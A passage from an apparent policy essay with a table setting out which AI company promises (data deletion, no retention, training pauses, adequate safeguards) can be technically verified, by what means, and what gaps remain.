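These tools also cannot settle what a vague promise means. A developer could prove how often its model refused forbidden requests in a fixed test, but somebody would still have to decide whether that refusal rate amounted to "adequate safeguards".

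| Promise | Strongest available proof | Status in late 2026 | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We set this test plan before seeing the results" | A published hash | Anthropic uses hashes for undisclosed software flaws | Other plans that the company hashed and never revealed |
| "We do not keep your requests" | Remote attestation with a public software log | Apple uses it in Private Cloud Compute | Rigged or physically compromised hardware, and flaws in the software |
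| "We have deleted your data" | Destruction of an encryption key inside secure hardware | Apple's servers do this at each restart | Copies made elsewhere, and models trained on the data |
| "You are using the model that auditors tested" | A zero-knowledge proof for each answer | Research prototypes | Whether the tests were good, and which models the company uses internally |
| "We did not train this model on your data" | A proof of training, or reruns of random stretches | Research prototypes and proposals | Forged records, and other models |
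| "Customers do not use our model for surveillance" | Attestation that a classifier is running | Proposal | Requests that look harmless, and what users do with the answers |
| "We have stopped large training runs" | A chip registry with inspections, network taps and power meters | Proposals, with small pilots of some parts | Hidden chips, and research that makes smaller runs more powerful |
| "We have adequate safeguards" | None; logs and hashes can show only which tests staff recorded | No technical proof | Somebody has to judge what is adequate |
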